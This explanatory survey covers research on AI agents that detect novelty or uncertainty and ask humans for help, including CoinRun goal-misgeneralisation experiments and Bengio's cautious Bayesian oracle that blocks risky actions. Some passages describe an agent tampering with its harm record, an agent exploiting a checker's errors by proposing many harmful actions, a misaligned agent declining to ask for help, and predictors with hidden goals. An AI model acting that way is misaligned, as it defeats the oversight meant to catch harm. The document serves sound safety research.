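*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the name inductive ambiguity identification to this task. A system should notice when its training data don't determine the right answer, and ask a person only then. The agenda retells an old parable in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks appear in sunny photographs and all the American tanks in cloudy ones, so the network learns to classify the tanks by brightness.

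A better system would detect that its training data contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and request a label for one. The tank and the clouds are both familiar, but the combination matters because a rule based on tanks and a rule based on brightness would classify it differently. An unusual cloud would be less familiar but probably wouldn't matter.

A Bayesian classifier would become uncertain about the Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day if its model had a variable for the relevance of brightness. Taylor and colleagues think finding the right variables is difficult in practice. They also consider conformal prediction too weak here, because a system that is right 95% of the time still makes errors, and a single error could be disastrous. "Knows what it knows" learners can avoid such errors, but only if their set of hypotheses includes a correct one. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning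 to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, rejects that condition as unrealistic, because a hypothesis has to fit inside the system and the actual universe is too large to fit.

The talk suggests a weaker condition, called a grain of truth. If Q is the system's prior and P is the prior it ought to have, then for some number k

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every hypothesis f

With k = 1,000, the system may give the correct hypothesis a probability that is too low by a factor of 1,000, which about ten bits of evidence would correct. The condition helps only if the system receives such evidence, and the tank photographs contain no evidence about which rule is right. MIRI described the initial results as promising but hadn't completed the work.

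### The case for agents that ask

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Plaut proposes a research agenda centred on asking for help. Plaut argues that many safety failures come from behaviour that worked in training but fails elsewhere, and that no training set can cover every situation. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear surfaces may encounter a vase. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so even a perfect learner would need information from another source. Constant supervision would take too many people, and they might react too slowly. Plaut therefore wants the agent to ask for help and do something safe until help arrives.

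A misaligned agent could choose not to ask for help. Plaut accepts this, and intends the method as part of training an agent to be unsure about its own goal, not as a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong goal.

### The coin that the agent ignored

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still skilfully avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end.

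In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could use measures of uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. They trained a second agent on the changed levels to act as the mentor. In 1,000 levels, the first agent took the mentor's advice on its next move whenever an uncertainty score crossed a threshold.

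Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities, including the largest probability and the entropy. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, and none was clearly the best. But the agent rarely requested help when it reached the coin, and made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It did better on the agent's internal features than on the screen image, where it barely improved on the action scores. However, for the same number of requests, asking at random moments did about as well as Deep-SVDD and significantly better than the action scores.

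To see how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking policies directly on the changed levels, which a real user couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method. The policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and had learned to ask near ledges instead. They infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

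This is another case of feature collapse, so a Gaussian process using those features would also fail to detect that the coin had moved. One using pixels would also have difficulty, because the coin covers so little of the screen that moving it hardly changes the distance between images.

A follow-up in 2026 by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, which Plaut reports, let the mentor finish the level once the agent had asked. Handing over a random share p of levels at the start then gives a simple baseline:

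average score = (1 − p) × agent's score + p × mentor's score

A detector is useful only if it beats this line, and neither an ensemble nor Deep-SVDD did. One of the two best methods used the largest action probability to decide when to ask for help. The other ignored the screen and asked for help with the same small probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of the levels that last that long, and by step 200 in 87%, so the mentor mostly takes over levels where the agent is stuck.

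Plaut concludes that established detectors may not work for goal misgeneralisation. This is a serious warning, but uncertainty may still be useful, since one of the two best methods was a basic uncertainty score. The step-by-step rule works only because running to the wall does no damage. Plaut suggests changing the game so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. The rule would then act too late, because it waits until the agent is stuck.

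Training on more varied levels helps as well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents were less likely to ignore the coin if its position had varied more often in training. But this works only if someone thinks to move the coin during training.

### A Gaussian process on a robot's features

The results are better for robots that already have rich features. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, worked with SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used its internal features for the training demonstrations to compute the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at each new situation. The variance formula doesn't contain the outputs, so they needed no labels and didn't have to retrain the model.

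One of their versions sets the length scale from the spacing of the demonstrations. The kernel equals 0.5 at a typical distance to the k-th nearest demonstration, where k is about the square root of their number, or 100 for 10,000 stored observations. This avoids the earlier failure, in which fitting a flat function removed the variance everywhere. The prior variance stays at 1, so an input far from all the demonstrations always gets a high score. The modeller still has to choose the rule for the length scale.

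On simulated household tasks, the method worked about as well as measuring the disagreement between two separately trained policies, whether the aim was to predict which tasks would fail, choose new demonstrations to collect, or decide when to hand over to a stronger policy. Its scores were up to about 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's own position could also show which input was unfamiliar, and scores computed after the model had combined its inputs could detect new combinations of familiar ones, like the cloudy Soviet tank.

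Keller and colleagues point out that this test mostly rewards recognising which tasks have few demonstrations. Chance variation between runs made it hard to judge whether the score identified the dangerous situations within a task. They therefore changed the inputs deliberately, and the Gaussian process matched or beat the ensemble at choosing when to hand over control. The stronger policy in that test had trained on the same kinds of change, so it could nearly always be expected to help more than an unprepared supervisor. The method also assumes that the features distinguish unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, and CoinRun shows that this assumption can fail.

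### Language models that can quit

Most of the evidence on language-model agents concerns caution rather than novelty detection. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment with Bonagiri and colleagues in which 12 language models attempted 144 simulated tasks using software tools and had the option of quitting. Another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

| Addition to the instructions | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
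|---|---|---|
| You may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit in listed situations, such as when you can't rule out harm | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The gain was larger for the commercial models, at 0.64 on average. This improvement is easy to make, but the experiment had no comparison in which the instructions stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the models may simply have become more careful. The tasks also didn't separate unfamiliar situations from familiar but risky ones, so the result doesn't show that the models can recognise unfamiliar situations.

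An earlier study by Plaut and colleagues gives some reason to think that language models have usable uncertainty. The study tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities from models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, but answers with higher probabilities were still more often correct, especially in more capable models. A threshold on the probability could therefore be useful even if the probability is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

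### What an agent can guarantee by asking

Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to none. It can't find out which is which without risking a permanent mistake. Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trying things out, so those guarantees hold only if every mistake is recoverable.

Plaut and colleagues proved that a mentor can remove this need. Their agent asks the mentor for help whenever its situation is too far from any it has experienced. Over time, both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero. For instance, if the number of requests equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask on 1% of its first 10,000 steps and 0.1% of its first million.

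The proof assumes that what is right in one situation remains a good guide in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. It therefore assumes a reliable novelty detector. A companion theorem by Liaw and Plaut replaces the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no such fallback. The theorem also requires rewards to change gradually as situations become less familiar.

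### Listening to the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make a stronger proposal in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, where a separate system checks each action before the agent takes it. They compare the system's hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a correct warning from a minority. If the committee always follows its most worried member, its estimate of harm can't be too low. But some theories fit the data badly, so the system should follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

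Their first theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. It assumes a finite or countable list of distinct theories, with the true theory on the list and given a positive prior probability. For a proposed action x, let τ̃ be the theory that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | x, τ, data)

With probability 1, after some amount of data, the chance of harm under the true theory never exceeds the chance under τ̃.

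The theorem holds because, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability and keeps it. If τ̃ predicted less harm than the true theory, it would need a higher posterior probability to be the maximiser, and no theory has one. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on what it does. The second theorem allows any dependence between them. It applies to a method that ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm under any kept theory is never below the true chance, whatever the action.

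This works because data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, so it nearly always stays among the theories kept. Unlike the first theorem, this one applies from the first observation.

### Three theories about a cat

Suppose the office-cleaning robot meets a cat and considers spraying cleaning fluid nearby. Three theories about the fluid remain, each with a prior of one third:

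- Harmless has a posterior of 0.90 and predicts a 1% chance of harm.
- Irritant has a posterior of 0.08 and predicts a 70% chance of harm.
- Poison has a posterior of 0.02 and predicts a 95% chance of harm.

The average is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.084. The first theorem's rule selects the irritant theory, which has the largest term in this sum. The second theorem's rule depends on α.

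| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision if the limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.4% | spray |
| First theorem | 70% | refuse |
| Second theorem, α = 0.1 | 1% | spray |
| Second theorem, α = 0.03 | 70% | refuse |
| Second theorem, α = 0.016 | 95% | refuse |

A guarantee with δ = 10% needs α below 0.033, and one with δ = 5% needs it below 0.017. With α = 0.1, the rule keeps only the harmless theory and is less cautious than the average.

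If the prior is trustworthy, a Bayesian could rightly object that 8.4% is the correct probability, and that anyone who finds it too risky should lower the limit to 5%. The cautious rule is more attractive when the prior isn't trustworthy, because it uses the weights only to decide which theories to keep.

The cautious rule partly answers the objection that the prior determines the estimate where there are no data. Suppose an action is harmful only if a hidden coin landed heads, and no available data bear on the coin. Averaging gives a 10% chance of harm if the prior probability of heads is 10%, and a 1% chance if it is 1%. The cautious rule gives 100% in both cases, provided α is below 0.01.

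Bengio and colleagues apply this to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the system would probably keep both. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the system can then block even the first attempt.

### The price of caution

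The experiment tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. A hidden list of ten binary values determined each lever's average payout, and a payout above a threshold made the machine explode. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005.

With α close to 0, the cautious rule refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. It refused very little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, a large α usually made the estimate of harm too low. The cautious rule therefore had no clear advantage over averaging, even in a game where the true theory was on the list.

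A limit on the risk of each action also has to be much stricter than one might expect, because the risk adds up over many actions. If every action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on overcaution. Simple theories that condemn harmless actions may fit any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help rule these theories out. This would make the proposal more like Plaut's and bring back the problem of scale. If 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and ask about 1% of them, people would have to answer 100,000 questions a day.

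### When the list contains every program

Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list. One could try to ensure this by listing every Turing machine, meaning every possible computer program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar. Its "Scientist AI" would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals, and could block an agent's action if the estimated risk was too high. The proposal sets no limit on the length of a theory, but each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability.

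This is subject to the limit Amodei and colleagues pointed out, that finite data support learning only among fairly short programs. Suppose the data are a million yes-or-no observations. A program that predicts every one correctly gains at most a million bits of evidence over a program that treats them as fair coin tosses. If the correct program is more than a million bits longer, its posterior probability is still lower. An accurate description of the robot's surroundings could easily be that long.

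The second theorem would still formally hold, since the correct program has a positive prior. But if that program is even 1,000 bits long, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. With α that small, much shorter programs of the form "everything as usual, except that this action is disastrous" would also stay on the list and block almost any action. A larger α would let the robot work, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

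Supporters have two replies. The first is that the posterior can still converge when the truth isn't on the list, by concentrating on the theories closest to the truth. Bengio and colleagues note this for independent data. However, closeness is measured on the distribution that produced the data, so the closest theory can be wrong about harm in situations the data don't cover. The cautious rule then bounds the harm that theory predicts, which may be lower than the real risk.

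The more promising reply is that a system may not need a theory that explains everything. A person considering a dangerous step imagines just a few ways it could go wrong. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds based on such partial explanations, but list this as an open problem. Other open problems are how to define harm in ordinary language, how to compute the posterior, and how to find the most cautious theory quickly enough.

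An agent could also learn to exploit approximation errors in the system that checks it. If the checker wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that proposes 1,000 independent harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

The Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the average over theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 proposal that researchers have tried such methods only on short theories in narrow domains. They also leave open which language the theories should be written in, although this choice determines which theories count as simple and therefore what the system expects where it has no data.

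Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is now developing the idea. It plans to train on data that distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", and to treat instructions as ambiguous. In July 2026 it released a formal safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises. The safety case's central argument is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals, because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Serious deception would also require many coordinated false answers, which training penalises.

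If its assumptions hold, the safety case removes one reason to distrust the checker. LawZero has proposed experiments to test those assumptions, and states that the argument doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. A predictor without goals could still make such an honest mistake, for example by reporting to the cleaning robot that the fluid is safe for cats when it isn't.
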